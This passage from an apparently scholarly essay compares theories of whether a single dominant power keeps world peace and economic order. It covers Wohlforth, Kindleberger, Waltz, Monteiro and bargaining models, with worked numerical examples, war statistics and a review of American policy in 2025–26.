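William Wohlforth combined these ideas in the 1999 article *The Stability of a Unipolar World*. Wohlforth thought the American lead was too large for other states to balance against, though many realists at the time expected them to start doing so. Nineteenth-century Britain had dominated at sea and in industry, but other states had bigger armies. The United States led in economic, military and technological power at once. Its geography also helped, because any rival in Europe or Asia would alarm its own neighbours before it could threaten a country across an ocean.

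He argued that this lead removed two old causes of great-power war. No state could hope to win a contest for leadership, so none would begin one. The lead was so obvious that a government was unlikely to mistakenly think it could beat the United States. Other major powers also had less reason to compete among themselves, because Washington could influence the outcome of their disputes.

Wohlforth predicted that American unipolarity would be durable as well as peaceful. He thought no state was likely to rival the United States in any of the main elements of power for many decades, and that with sensible policy unipolarity might last as long as Cold War bipolarity had. That would take it into the mid-2030s. No rival has fought the United States for leadership since he wrote, though China's economy has already matched America's by some measures.

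Wohlforth and his frequent co-author Stephen Brooks returned to the question in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023). They accept that the American lead has shrunk, and describe the system as partially unipolar, whereas after the Cold War it was totally unipolar. But they deny that it has become bipolar or multipolar. China is the only plausible rival, and it lacks America's global military reach and network of allies. They have also argued that modern weapons are so complex that a country with a large economy can no longer quickly build a leading military. This conflicts with Gilpin's view that a leader's technology spreads fairly easily. China is already a great power by Lind's threshold, so the disagreement is partly about how to define a pole.

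It is less clear whether partial unipolarity should still prevent miscalculation, because two governments could agree that the United States is stronger worldwide but disagree about who would win a war near China's coast. Wohlforth's original argument was strongest when the United States had a large lead almost everywhere its rivals might fight.

### Whether certainty restrains the strong

If everyone agrees about who would win, the weaker state has good reason not to resist, but the stronger state has no obvious reason to stop making demands. Suppose the province is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. A weaker state with a 25 percent chance of winning would fight rather than accept less than 15. If its chance falls to 5 percent, it expects to lose 5 by fighting and would do better to hand over the whole province. Neither case would lead to war, but the weaker state would be much worse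 off in the second.

Blainey's reasoning allows for this. He was explaining war, and a state that surrenders a province without a fight is at peace. He could also say that a strong state rarely needs to attack because it can get what it wants by negotiating. But this assumes that the weak will recognise their weakness and yield. In 416 BC Athens demanded the submission of Melos, a small island it could easily defeat. The Melians refused, hoping that Sparta would rescue them, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Blainey could call this a disagreement about strength, since the Melians were too optimistic. But if the only evidence of disagreement is the outbreak of war, no war could disprove his thesis.

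Gilpin expected strong states to keep expanding until the burden of further gains became too great, rather than restrain themselves. He also noted that a state can always have peace by surrendering to an aggressor. The burden of enforcing demands therefore limits what a leader demands, and a leader that could enforce every demand easily would have little reason to stop.

He also gave a reason why weaker states might resist small demands. The Athenian leader Pericles told his citizens that if they gave way over Megara, Sparta would immediately demand something greater. Athens was not weak, but the argument applies to weaker states too. A state may yield to a more prestigious power without a fight, but yielding lowers its own prestige and invites the next demand. A state that expects a series of demands may prefer to fight over the first one, even with poor odds, if it thinks its odds will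 get worse.

Wohlforth avoided much of the difficulty by claiming only that unipolarity removed rivalry for leadership and balance-of-power competition among the major powers. He did not expect it to end conflict in general or let Washington win every dispute. He worried more that the United States would do too little to maintain order than that it would do too much. His argument explains why other great powers would not challenge the United States, but not why the United States would refrain from attacking a weak state. The record of wars can show whether it has done so more often since 1991.

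## Kindleberger's argument that an open world economy needs a leader

Wohlforth worried that the United States would do too little to maintain order. Charles Kindleberger thought it had already made that mistake between the world wars, and that the Great Depression was the result. Before he taught economics at MIT, Kindleberger worked at the US State Department, where he helped prepare the proposal that became the Marshall Plan. He set out his argument in *The World in Depression* (1973), the main source of hegemonic stability theory.

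Kindleberger thought the slump of 1929 became so deep and lasted so long because no country took responsibility for stabilising the world economy. In a passage quoted in Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, he listed three things a leader has to do. The leader keeps its market open to distress goods, which producers can't sell elsewhere. It lends more abroad when business is bad, which is when private lenders pull back. In a panic it acts as lender of last resort, advancing cash against sound assets that frightened investors won't buy. Britain had done all this before 1914, but Kindleberger wrote that by 1929 it was no longer able to, and the United States was unwilling.

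### How the Depression spread

Foreign lending failed first. New foreign bond issues in the United States fell from $842 million in the first half of 1928 to $409 million in the second, according to *The Impact of the Depression*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study. London did not fill the gap, because new foreign issues there also fell, from an average of £14.7 million a month to £9.8 million late in the year. In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) blamed the New York stock-market boom, which raised interest rates and kept American money at home. Germany, Australia and Argentina had depended on American loans. After the crash of October 1929, the New York Federal Reserve cut its discount rate from 6 percent to 2.5 percent by June 1930, and foreign lending briefly recovered.

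American banks, busy with the aftermath of the crash, cut off credit to the brokers who bought imported goods. Prices of coffee, copper, rubber, tin and other imports fell by 10 to 25 percent and did not recover, and the countries that exported them badly needed buyers.

Congress meanwhile raised tariffs through the Hawley-Smoot Tariff Act, which became law in June 1930 although 1,028 American economists had asked President Hoover to veto it. Foreign governments lodged 34 formal protests, and some began retaliating before the bill had passed. Canada raised its rates on a quarter of its imports from the United States. Kindleberger (1990), in *Historical Economics*, did not think the tariff had much direct effect on American imports. He cited a government study that found no trace of it in the import figures, mainly because the slump had changed trade so much. He thought the tariff mattered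 because it showed other countries that the United States would not look after the world economy.

In May 1931 the Creditanstalt, a large Viennese bank, collapsed. Depositors then ran on German banks, and when an agreement froze foreign bank loans to Germany, investors turned to selling pounds. The Bank for International Settlements, founded the year before, tried to arrange rescue loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to central Europe, and neither the United States nor France took its place. Britain left the gold standard on 21 September, and by December the pound had fallen from $4.86 to $3.25. The dollar, the mark and other currencies still tied to gold became more expensive, which pushed prices down further in those countries. Most of the world's economies reached their low point in mid-1932, but the United States slumped again in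 early 1933, when all its banks closed for a time.

Britain also stopped providing an open market. In February 1932 it put a 10 percent duty on a wide range of imports. Eighteen countries asked to negotiate mutual reductions, and Britain turned them all down because it wanted to reach agreements within its empire first.

Economists now tend to explain the Depression differently from Kindleberger. *Still Fettered After All These Years* (Eichengreen, 2002) describes a near-consensus that central banks made serious mistakes, that the international monetary system spread the damage, and that banking crises and the collapse of the gold standard made it worse. *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009) found large differences in how much countries turned to protection, and those that stayed on gold generally restricted trade more. By this account, the blame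 lies with a monetary rule that many countries followed at once. Kindleberger could still be right that a large loan to Austria and Germany in 1931 would have stopped the panic, but a leader determined to defend the gold standard might have prolonged the fall in prices.

### Why one large country might pay for everyone

Kindleberger treated economic stability as a *public good*, a benefit that nobody can withhold from others and that one user does not reduce for the rest. A country that contributes nothing to a financial rescue still escapes the panic.

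Suppose an emergency fund costs 30 to run and brings the world benefits worth 100, which countries receive in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with 40 percent of the world economy gains 40, so it can pay the whole bill and still be 10 better off, while the other countries gain 60 without paying.

Now suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries. Each would gain 5 from the fund, so none will pay 30 for it alone. If they split the bill, each would pay 1.5 and come out 3.5 ahead, but each would do better if the other nineteen paid. Unless they can enforce an agreement, they will probably never set up the fund.

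The example also shows why a leader's decline might matter. If the large country's share falls to 25 percent, it would pay 30 to gain 25, so it stops paying, even though the fund is worth as much to the world as before. This roughly describes Britain in Kindleberger's account. The interwar United States fits less well, because it was large enough to benefit from leading but refused to lead. Size can make leadership worthwhile, but a government also has to recognise the benefit and persuade its voters.

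### Benevolent and coercive leaders

Kindleberger expected the leader to contribute more than its share and tolerate free riders. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) called this the benevolent strand of the theory and distinguished it from a coercive strand, in which the leader makes other states contribute. In *A Really Big Question*, a chapter on the theory's history, Cohen (2008) traced the coercive strand to Gilpin and the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who thought a leading state opens markets because doing so serves its own interests, including its security.

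In the example, the leader could threaten to shut other countries out of its market unless they paid 25 towards the fund. The leader would then come out 35 ahead, and the others would still gain 35. If it demanded 70, the others would lose 10 overall and be better off with no fund. A coercive leader can therefore be good or bad for other countries, depending on how much it charges.

Kindleberger seems to have been unhappy with what political scientists made of his idea. In the 1990s he co-wrote an essay on the German currency reform of 1948, which Meardon (2014), in *On Kindleberger and hegemony*, describes as an effort to reclaim the theory from them.

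### Whether a group could replace the leader

Snidal's main objection was that the theory assumes countries can't act together. Suppose the leader's share of the world economy in the example has shrunk to 25 percent and two other countries have 25 percent each. Any two of them would together gain 50 from a fund that costs 30, so they have good reason to share the bill.

A group might even do better than the old leader. Suppose enlarging the fund would add 100 in benefits and 50 in costs. The leader at its peak would have gained only 40 from the enlargement, so it would not have paid the extra 50. The three countries together would gain 75, so they would pay it. Each would then pay about 27 of the total bill of 80, receive 50 in benefits and come out 23 ahead, compared with 10 for the leader at its peak. The small countries would still pay nothing and would get twice the benefit. Snidal found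 the same kind of result in his own models, where a leader's decline can leave the world better off and the gains more fairly divided.

However, each of the three would like the other two to pay. The smaller fund would still be worthwhile for two countries, so the third could drop out and get 25 without paying, slightly more than it gets by cooperating.

The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments can resist this temptation if they expect to keep dealing with one another, because a country that cheats now may lose others' cooperation later. He argued that international institutions help by making the rules clear and cheating easier to notice. Keohane thought that a leader was useful for setting up these institutions, but that they could outlast its dominance. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade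 Organization (WTO), had no power to enforce its rules. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) argue in *Choosing How to Cooperate* that it still helped countries cooperate by clarifying what they expected of each other.

Kindleberger hoped that habits of cooperation would survive, but he doubted that institutions could handle a panic. In his 1988 paper he noted that a lender of last resort may have to act within hours, while the International Monetary Fund takes much longer to decide. He preferred swap lines, through which central banks lend each other their currencies, but these work only if the central banks with strong currencies are willing to use them. The Federal Reserve used swap lines on a large scale in the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Charles Kindleberger the dollar system and financial crises* treats them as a modern international lender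 of last resort. This supports Kindleberger's argument, at least on crisis lending, because the lender was the central bank of the leading economy.

The record is also a weaker test of Keohane's argument than it first appears. He was writing when most experts thought American dominance was ending. The American share of world output had fallen from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter in the mid-1970s, and in 1971 the United States had stopped exchanging dollars for gold. But the decline then levelled off. Cohen reports that Keohane later conceded the point to Susan Strange, a British scholar who had called America's lost hegemony a myth. The postwar institutions survived the 1980s and 1990s, but the United States was still the leader during those decades.

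Stone and colleagues later built a model in which countries deal with each other repeatedly and the leader decides how much to ask of the others. In this model, a very large leader builds institutions with a small group of committed contributors, while a smaller leader settles for a broader group that does less. More countries generally take part as the leader weakens, so its decline changes the form of cooperation but need not end it.

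### Whether a leader can enforce monetary rules

Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, asked whether a dominant country could stop others from breaking the rules of a fixed exchange rate system. In his model, a country that devalues its currency takes output from others because its exports become cheaper. But each devaluation disrupts the monetary system, which harms countries in proportion to their size.

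Suppose devaluing wins a country 5 units of output and costs the world 20. A country with a tenth of the world economy bears only 2 of that cost, so it gains 3 by devaluing. The leader, with the other nine tenths, could devalue in return and win back the 5, but it would bear 18 of the additional cost, so it does nothing. If the two countries were equal in size, each would bear 10, and neither would devalue for a gain of 5. If the gain were 15, both would be tempted, but each would know that the other would retaliate, leaving both worse off.

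In this model, equal countries are best at keeping each other to the rules. The leader rarely breaks them, but it can't credibly threaten small countries that do. This is nearly the opposite of what hegemonic stability theory predicts. Defenders of the theory can reply that the model leaves out other ways to influence small countries. As Eichengreen recognised, a leader can offer them loans or threaten to withdraw military protection.

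Eichengreen also found mixed evidence in monetary history. A dominant economy helps explain why the gold standard ran fairly smoothly before 1914, as did the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in its early years after the Second World War. But even in those periods, international negotiation and collaboration played a central part. Like Gilpin, he concluded that leaders tended to weaken themselves by stabilising the system. Under Bretton Woods, for example, the United States supplied the world with dollars until foreigners held more of them than its gold could cover.

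### Whether a leader would want free trade

A country large enough to lead may also be large enough to profit from tariffs. If it taxes an import, foreign sellers may cut their prices to keep its business, so they pay part of the tax. The political scientist John Conybeare argued that leading countries therefore have the strongest incentive to exploit weaker ones.

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that a leader may forgo the most profitable tariff because it cares about its long-run reputation. The British case suggests that this need not be expensive. Gowa cites an estimate by the economic historian McCloskey that free trade cost nineteenth-century Britain at most 4 percent of national income, compared with the most profitable tariff. Irwin put the immediate loss at about 0.5 percent, but found that Britain gained once he included the tariff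 cuts that its example encouraged abroad.

Gowa thought the theory's critics had overstated their case. In her view, its assumptions capture real barriers to free trade, including the difficulty governments have in knowing what others are doing. But she faulted the theory for ignoring power politics. Trade makes both sides richer, and either side can spend the gains on weapons, so a leader has reason to favour its allies, as the United States did during the Cold War.

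Free trade is often not a public good, because a country can keep others out of its market. Stone and colleagues give China's long wait to join the WTO as an example. They add that GATT members chose to extend their tariff cuts to one another because negotiating separately with every country would have been too much work.

Krasner compared the distribution of power with the openness of trade in six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, and his theory explained only three. Trade theory and the historical record therefore give only modest support to the claim that a leader keeps markets open. The case for a leader looks stronger in financial crises, when countries may have no time to negotiate.

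### From economic order to peace

Kindleberger's theory is about order and doesn't claim that a leader prevents wars, so any link to peace needs a separate argument. Slumps may bring aggressive governments to power. The Nazis made large gains in the German election of September 1930, and Hitler became chancellor in early 1933. If a lender of last resort had stopped the panic of 1931, Hitler might never have taken office. This is plausible, but the slump can't be the whole explanation, because the United States also had a severe depression and did not become aggressive.

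Britain was leading an open world economy in 1914 when it went to war with Germany, one of its most important trading partners. This counts against another argument, that trade prevents war by making it too costly. At best, economic leadership removes one cause of war.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

Kindleberger expected American leadership to weaken. In 1973 he hoped that it would revive, that Europe would take over, or that governments would give real authority to international institutions. He feared that the United States and Europe would compete to lead, or that each would block the other's plans. In 1988 he described the United States as a faltering leader with no successor ready. The second Trump administration is a useful test of his argument because the United States is still large enough to lead, but the administration openly questions the cost of leading.

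The Trump administration made the American market less open. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every country. Tariffs on Chinese goods rose above 100 percent before a truce in May. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind most of the new tariffs did not authorise them. Trump then imposed another general tariff under a different law.

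The United States also cut foreign aid. After a freeze in January 2025, it cancelled more than 80 percent of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development, and that July it closed USAID as a separate agency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said much of the spending had not served American interests. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

In security policy, the administration mostly tried to make allies pay more. Under American pressure, NATO members agreed in June 2025 to aim to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and related areas by 2035. European governments also began paying for American weapons for Ukraine, many of which the United States had previously donated.

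The United States still lent in a crisis, but selectively. In October 2025 the Treasury agreed a $20 billion swap line with Argentina to support its currency shortly before an election. Trump, an ally of President Javier Milei, said the United States would be less generous if Milei's side lost. Kindleberger wanted a lender of last resort to stabilise the whole system, but this loan seems to have been meant at least as much to support a friendly government.

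Stephen Miran, then the chair of Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, defended the policy in April 2025 with an argument close to the public-goods model. He argued that the United States gives the world military protection and dollar assets to hold as reserves, and that foreign demand for dollars makes American exports less competitive. He said other countries should therefore contribute by accepting tariffs without retaliating, buying more American goods, spending more on defence or sending money to the Treasury. Miran was in effect defending Snidal's coercive version. He had a point about costs, since the theory predicts that a leader will stop supplying a public good once it pays more than it gains.

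Many economists and political scientists disagreed. The economist Adam Posen compared the United States to an insurer that had begun charging more for less cover, and he expected its customers to spend more on protecting themselves. Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in 2025 that Trump was undermining the trade ties and trust on which American influence depended.

The trade war of 2025 did less damage than the one in the early 1930s. China and Canada retaliated, but most countries did not, and world trade continued to grow that year. In January 2026 the European Union signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded talks on another with India. This kind of cooperation without the leader fits Keohane's argument. But there was no banking panic in 2025 like the one in 1931, so the year was not a test of whether anyone else could replace American crisis lending.

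The NATO agreement fits the coercive version of the theory best, because allies promised to pay more and the alliance continued. The tariffs are harder to defend as a charge for public goods, since an open market is one of the things Kindleberger wanted a leader to provide. In January 2026 Trump also threatened eight European countries with tariffs to make Denmark give up Greenland, which was a demand for territory rather than for a contribution to shared costs. He withdrew the threat within days.

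## The realist reply that unbalanced power is dangerous in any hands

Denmark had been an American ally for more than 75 years when Trump made that threat. Kenneth Waltz probably would not have been surprised. He thought weaker states had reason to fear a much stronger one even if its leaders meant well, because nobody could make it keep behaving well.

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) dealt only with systems of two or more great powers. He argued that states seek security first, so those that are free to choose tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. After the Soviet collapse left the United States as the only great power, Waltz applied this reasoning to it in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000).

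### Why good intentions do not reassure

Waltz accepted that American leaders believed they were acting for peace and justice. But a powerful state defines those words to its own liking, and other countries may disagree. He thought democracy was no safeguard because citizens of democracies tend to assume their country is good whatever it does. In the early 1970s, for example, the United States worked to undermine Chile's elected government. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, saw no reason to let a country go communist through "the irresponsibility of its own people".

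Even a government that everyone trusts will eventually leave office. Weaker states have to plan their defences decades ahead, and they can't know who will run the strongest state by then. They can't fully verify the present government's intentions either, since an aggressive leader would make the same promises as a peaceful one. Waltz quoted Immanuel Kant, who thought that a neighbour's greater power could injure a weaker country even if the neighbour had done nothing.

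Waltz also thought that a state without rivals would make more mistakes. During the Cold War the Soviet threat kept American policy fairly constant, and each superpower had to consider how the other would react. He expected that without a serious threat, policy would become capricious and follow domestic politics. His example was Bosnia, where the United States did little about mass killing until Senator Robert Dole made it an election issue.

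Waltz's main example was the expansion of NATO into eastern Europe. President Clinton promoted it with speeches in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which have many voters of east European descent, and arms manufacturers lobbied for it. Waltz considered it a folly that would push Russia towards China. He thought the United States could indulge in it because no other state could punish it in the short run.

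But the example is awkward for Waltz, because Polish and Czech leaders were pressing to join. These weak states wanted the strongest state in the world to protect them, and it worried them much less than Russia did. Waltz's partial answer was that Europeans accepted American leadership because they preferred a dominant power across an ocean to one next door. But he then has to accept that distance and history affect how threatening a powerful state seems.

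Waltz expected other states to restore a balance eventually, and named China, Japan, Russia and a European coalition as candidates. China has since risen much as he predicted, but Japan has not built the nuclear weapons he expected, and no broad alliance against the United States has formed. He explained the delay by noting that earlier great wars had left several great powers able to balance one another, while the Cold War left only one. That is reasonable, but it makes the lack of balancing weak evidence about whether other states were afraid.

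### Weak states without a patron

Waltz explained why other states might fear a single great power but said less about how that fear would lead to war. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro supplied a mechanism in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He divided the other states into major powers, which have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out attack by the leading state, and minor powers, which don't. Today, having that chance means having nuclear weapons, so by his definition North Korea is a major power and Japan is a minor one.

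When there are two great powers, a weak state threatened by one can ask the other for help. Suppose a leading state wants something worth 100 from a weak state. It has a 95 percent chance of winning a war and expects losses worth 10, so attacking is worth 95 − 10 = 85. If a rival great power protects the weak state, the leading state's chance of winning might fall to 50 percent and its expected losses might rise to 60. Attacking is then worth 50 − 60 = −10, so the leading state leaves the weak state alone.

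With only one great power, no such protector exists. Major powers are poor substitutes because they can't send large forces far from home. Their own survival is also secure, so they have little reason to quarrel with the leader. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." He thought the Soviet Union would have prevented the defeat.

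Monteiro expected most minor powers to go along with the leader. The exceptions, which he called recalcitrant minor powers, would be states with little to lose from upsetting the existing arrangements, often because the leader has allied with a regional enemy. Since nobody will protect them, they try to protect themselves, and nuclear weapons are the surest way to do so.

Michael Beckley doubted that this problem was unique to a world with one great power. In a debate over Monteiro's later book, published by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), he pointed out that only some minor powers had a patron during the Cold War, and that many of those still considered building nuclear weapons because they feared abandonment. Both superpowers also regularly clashed with weak states. He added that no country had begun a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Syria may be an exception, because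 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that a building Israel bombed there in 2007 was very likely a secret reactor.

Beckley also argued that a leader without rivals has less reason to attack. In the Cold War Washington worried that losing an obscure country would strengthen Moscow, whereas a defiant minor power with no great power behind it is only a small problem. But Christopher Layne, a realist in the same debate, wrote of a "unipole's temptation" to use force often, because force seems to require little sacrifice and nobody can stop the leader. He thought a leader would also fight in unimportant places to convince its allies that it would keep its promises to defend them. Beckley was describing a leader that weighs its interests carefully, but Waltz thought an unchecked state would stop doing so.

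### Three strategies and the wars they make likely

Monteiro thought a single great power could choose among or combine three strategies, each of which would make some kind of war more likely. By his account, the United States combined all three from late 2001 to 2005, when it tried to remake the Middle East, defended existing arrangements in Europe and East Asia, and largely stayed out of Africa.

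Under *defensive dominance*, the leader tries to preserve existing borders, alignments and the distribution of power. Recalcitrant states can't be sure the leader will keep to this, so they arm. The leader objects, because a nuclear-armed opponent is much harder to coerce and its neighbours may arm in turn. Some weak states will refuse to stop, because giving way would certainly end their chance of a deterrent, while refusing might not lead to war, though they would probably lose if it did. The leader may then attack before they have finished arming. War can also start when a weak state makes a small grab for territory or influence, wrongly expecting the leader to tolerate it. The leader itself may not know what it will tolerate until this happens.

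Under *offensive dominance*, the leader tries to improve its position by taking territory, changing other states' alignments or weakening those states. Its demands then threaten the survival of some governments, which are likely to resist. An attack on one also encourages the rest to arm faster. North Korea avoided openly building a bomb in the 1990s, but in April 2003, two weeks after American troops took Baghdad, it told American officials that it had nuclear weapons. In 2011 Monteiro expected Iran to continue its nuclear programme and thought the United States would use force against Iran if necessary. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

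Under *disengagement*, the leader leaves other regions alone, so it no longer restrains the states there. If a region has two strong states, they concentrate on each other and can't find allies nearby. If it has several, they may misjudge one another's strength or join forces against a weaker neighbour. Monteiro expected wars in both cases, though the leader would not fight in them.

Disengagement keeps the leader out of war only if the leader ends its alliances and brings its troops home from every region except its own. A partial withdrawal would leave recalcitrant states afraid of it. The United States has never tried full disengagement, so Monteiro had no record to test his claim against and relied partly on other analysts' forecasts. Robert Lieber, for example, thought that without American protection, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have strong reasons to build nuclear weapons.

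Monteiro limited his theory to systems in which other states keep significant freedom of action. He thought that if the leading state could control all other states' foreign policies or destroy all their nuclear forces in a first strike, the system might no longer be anarchic and his theory would not apply.

### Monteiro's count of American wars

Monteiro dated the end of the Cold War to 1989, when Moscow let its east European client states go their own way. Using the Correlates of War list of interstate wars, he counted four American wars after that: Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003 to 2010. By his count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years up to 2011, or 59 percent. Extending a tally by Bruce Porter, he put the total since 1776 at 46 years of war. That leaves 33 years of war before 1990, or about 15 percent of the time.

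He also compared the great powers of three periods. A great-power year is one great power in one calendar year, so the two superpowers account for 88 great-power years in the 44 years from 1946 to 1989.

| | 1816–1945: several great powers | 1946–1989: two | 1990–2011: one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Interstate wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
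| Such wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |

The large jump in the last column depends heavily on which states are counted as great powers. Monteiro changed the Correlates of War list, counting only the two superpowers from 1946 and only the United States from 1990. China fought no interstate war between 1990 and 2011, so including it throughout that period would halve the 59 percent figure.

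The Cold War figure also averages two very different countries. The United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, which accounts for 13 of the 14 years in the table. It was at war for 30 percent of the Cold War, so the share of time it spent at war roughly doubled afterwards, although the averaged figure makes the increase look nearly fourfold.

Another problem is deciding when a war ended. Wohlforth (2012) pointed out that Afghanistan and Iraq soon had new, internationally recognised governments, and that American troops were then helping those governments fight insurgents. He attributed more than 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990 to that phase. If we count only the years in which the United States was fighting another government (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), the total falls from 13 years to 4, or 18 percent of the period.

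Monteiro also treats similar wars differently in his table. The Soviet Union spent most of the 1980s fighting insurgents in Afghanistan on behalf of a friendly government, but those years can't be in the table, because Korea and Vietnam account for all but one of the war years counted for the Cold War. Adding ten years for the Soviet war would raise the Cold War figure from 16 to 27 percent.

The number of wars is stronger evidence for the realist expectation that an unchecked power will fight more often. The United States entered two interstate wars in the 44 years before 1990 and four in the 22 years after, four times the earlier rate. But six wars are too few to rule out chance or the decisions of particular presidents as the explanation.

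### Which wars count

In his 2012 reply, Wohlforth repeated that his case for American dominance, which he had since developed with Brooks, concerned only rivalry among the major powers. Small wars against weak states on the edges of the system were therefore not evidence against it. He called Monteiro's statistics "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'".

Wohlforth preferred to measure peace across the whole world. His measures were the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that a given state is at war and the size of armies relative to the economy. He suggested that the best measure might be the chance that any individual will die in organised violence. He wrote that, by all of these measures, the years since 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. He was writing before the much deadlier wars of the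 2020s, and he acknowledged that researchers disagreed about why war had declined.

Monteiro had anticipated much of this. A world with one great power can't, by definition, have a war between great powers, so he didn't take the absence of such wars as a sign of peace. He compared that reasoning to an argument from the Cold War, when scholars called the system peaceful because the superpowers were not fighting each other and overlooked their wars against weaker states. He thought it was hard to say how much of the fall in deaths was due to the distribution of power, since part of it might reflect the American decision to build an expensive military designed to keep casualties low.

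Monteiro is right that the definition of unipolarity rules out war between great powers. But it doesn't rule out war between the United States and Russia or China, which he classed as major powers, so the absence of such a war needs an explanation. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), he attributed it largely to nuclear weapons. A state that can already deter an invasion has less need to match American conventional forces, provided that Washington doesn't try to hold back that state's economy or overturn the regional status quo. If he is right, American dominance contributed less to peace among the strongest states than Wohlforth thought.

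The two agreed more than their language suggests. Both thought that while the United States remained dominant, it was unlikely to fight a war with a major power, and both expected some wars elsewhere. By 2015 Monteiro was claiming less than his table had suggested. He argued that the leader's strategy affects the type of conflict more than the amount, and that it is hard to show that having one great power makes the world more peaceful than having several.

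The remaining disagreement is largely about whose peace to measure. One measure is the chance of dying in war, which counts every person equally and gives great weight to avoiding another world war, since that could kill more people than dozens of small wars. On that measure, a leader that regularly attacks weak states but prevents one great-power war has made the world much safer. Another measure is the share of years that great powers spend at war. It shows how often the leader fights, which matters a great deal to its soldiers and the countries it attacks, but it is a poor measure of how violent the rest of the world is.

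Neither measure shows how likely the leader is to attack a government that defies it. Estimating that would require comparing weak states that defied a great power during the Cold War with similar states that have done so since. Wohlforth suggested such comparisons. He suspected that losing a patron might harm weak states less than Monteiro thought, because alliances can also spread and prolong wars, and many scholars think superpower rivalry made regional conflicts deadlier.

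Wohlforth conceded that his original argument was incomplete, because a large American lead doesn't by itself keep the other major powers from fighting one another. The United States also has to choose to keep protecting its allies in Europe and Asia. Waltz's objection applies to that choice too, because a later president can reverse it.

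## Bargaining models, in which peace depends on benefits matching power

Waltz feared a dominant power because nobody could hold it to its promises. Bargaining theorists also blame many wars on unenforceable promises, but they don't think unequal power is either dangerous or safe in itself. They treat war as a failed negotiation. In their models, two states can live in peace at any balance of power, as long as each state's share of the benefits roughly matches its chance of winning a war. War becomes more likely when the shares no longer match those chances, or when both sides can see that they soon won't.

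### Why any war is a puzzle

Two states that agree about their chances of winning can find a division that both prefer to a costly war, as in the example of the disputed province. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed that such a division exists whatever the odds, as long as the prize can be divided and neither side enjoys gambling. He argued that a theory of war therefore has to explain why states don't reach such a deal.

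Fearon thought several familiar explanations of war failed this test. Waltz had written in 1959 that wars occur because nothing prevents them. That explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose such a wasteful way to settle a dispute. It is also not enough to say that each side expected to gain from war, since each could have gained more from a deal.

Fearon concluded that rational governments miss these deals mainly because they hide information from each other or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. He gave less weight to the idea that some prizes can't be divided, because governments can usually add money or other concessions to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. He left out irrational leaders and leaders who start wars whose burdens fall on other people, though he thought the second group was very important in practice.

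### When a state will demand change

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, applied this approach to the dispute between the two schools. He pointed out that as a state grows stronger, its rival becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but the state also demands more. Organski's school emphasises the first of these opposing effects, and balance-of-power theorists emphasise the second.

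Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. If they are equally strong and hold half each, each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, which is less than it already has, so neither wants to fight. Now suppose one state has an 80 percent chance of winning and holds 80 percent of the prize. It expects 0.7 from war and its rival expects 0.1. Both again have more than they would get by fighting, so in this example preponderance is as peaceful as parity.

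But if the states are equally strong and one of them holds only 10 percent of the prize, that state still expects 0.4 from war, so it can credibly threaten to fight unless it gets more. Powell calls such a state dissatisfied, a narrower use of the word than Organski's. A state that hates the international order but would lose a war over it counts as satisfied in Powell's model. The two states can't both be dissatisfied, because what they expect from war adds up to less than the whole prize.

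Dissatisfaction doesn't have to lead to war. If the richer state knows that war would cost its rival 0.1, it can raise the rival's share to 0.4 and keep 0.6. It prefers this concession because it would expect only 0.4 from fighting.

### How secrets turn a demand into a risk of war

In practice, the richer state doesn't know how much its rival fears war, and the rival has good reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight. Powell examined a case in which each state thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

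If the same two equally strong states split the prize 90–10 and war would cost the richer one 0.5, the richer state expects nothing from fighting. If it raises its rival's share to 0.5, even a rival for which war is costless will accept, and the richer state keeps 0.5. If it leaves the split unchanged, the rival attacks whenever its own cost of war is below 0.4. The chance of that is 40 percent, so the richer state expects 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Its best choice is to raise the rival's share to 0.25, which carries a 25 percent risk of attack and gives it an expected 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. It accepts this risk of a war it does not want because removing the risk would mean giving up half the prize.

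Powell then averaged over every cost the richer state might have. The chance of war depends only on the gap between a state's chance of winning and its share of the prize:

chance of war = gap − gap²

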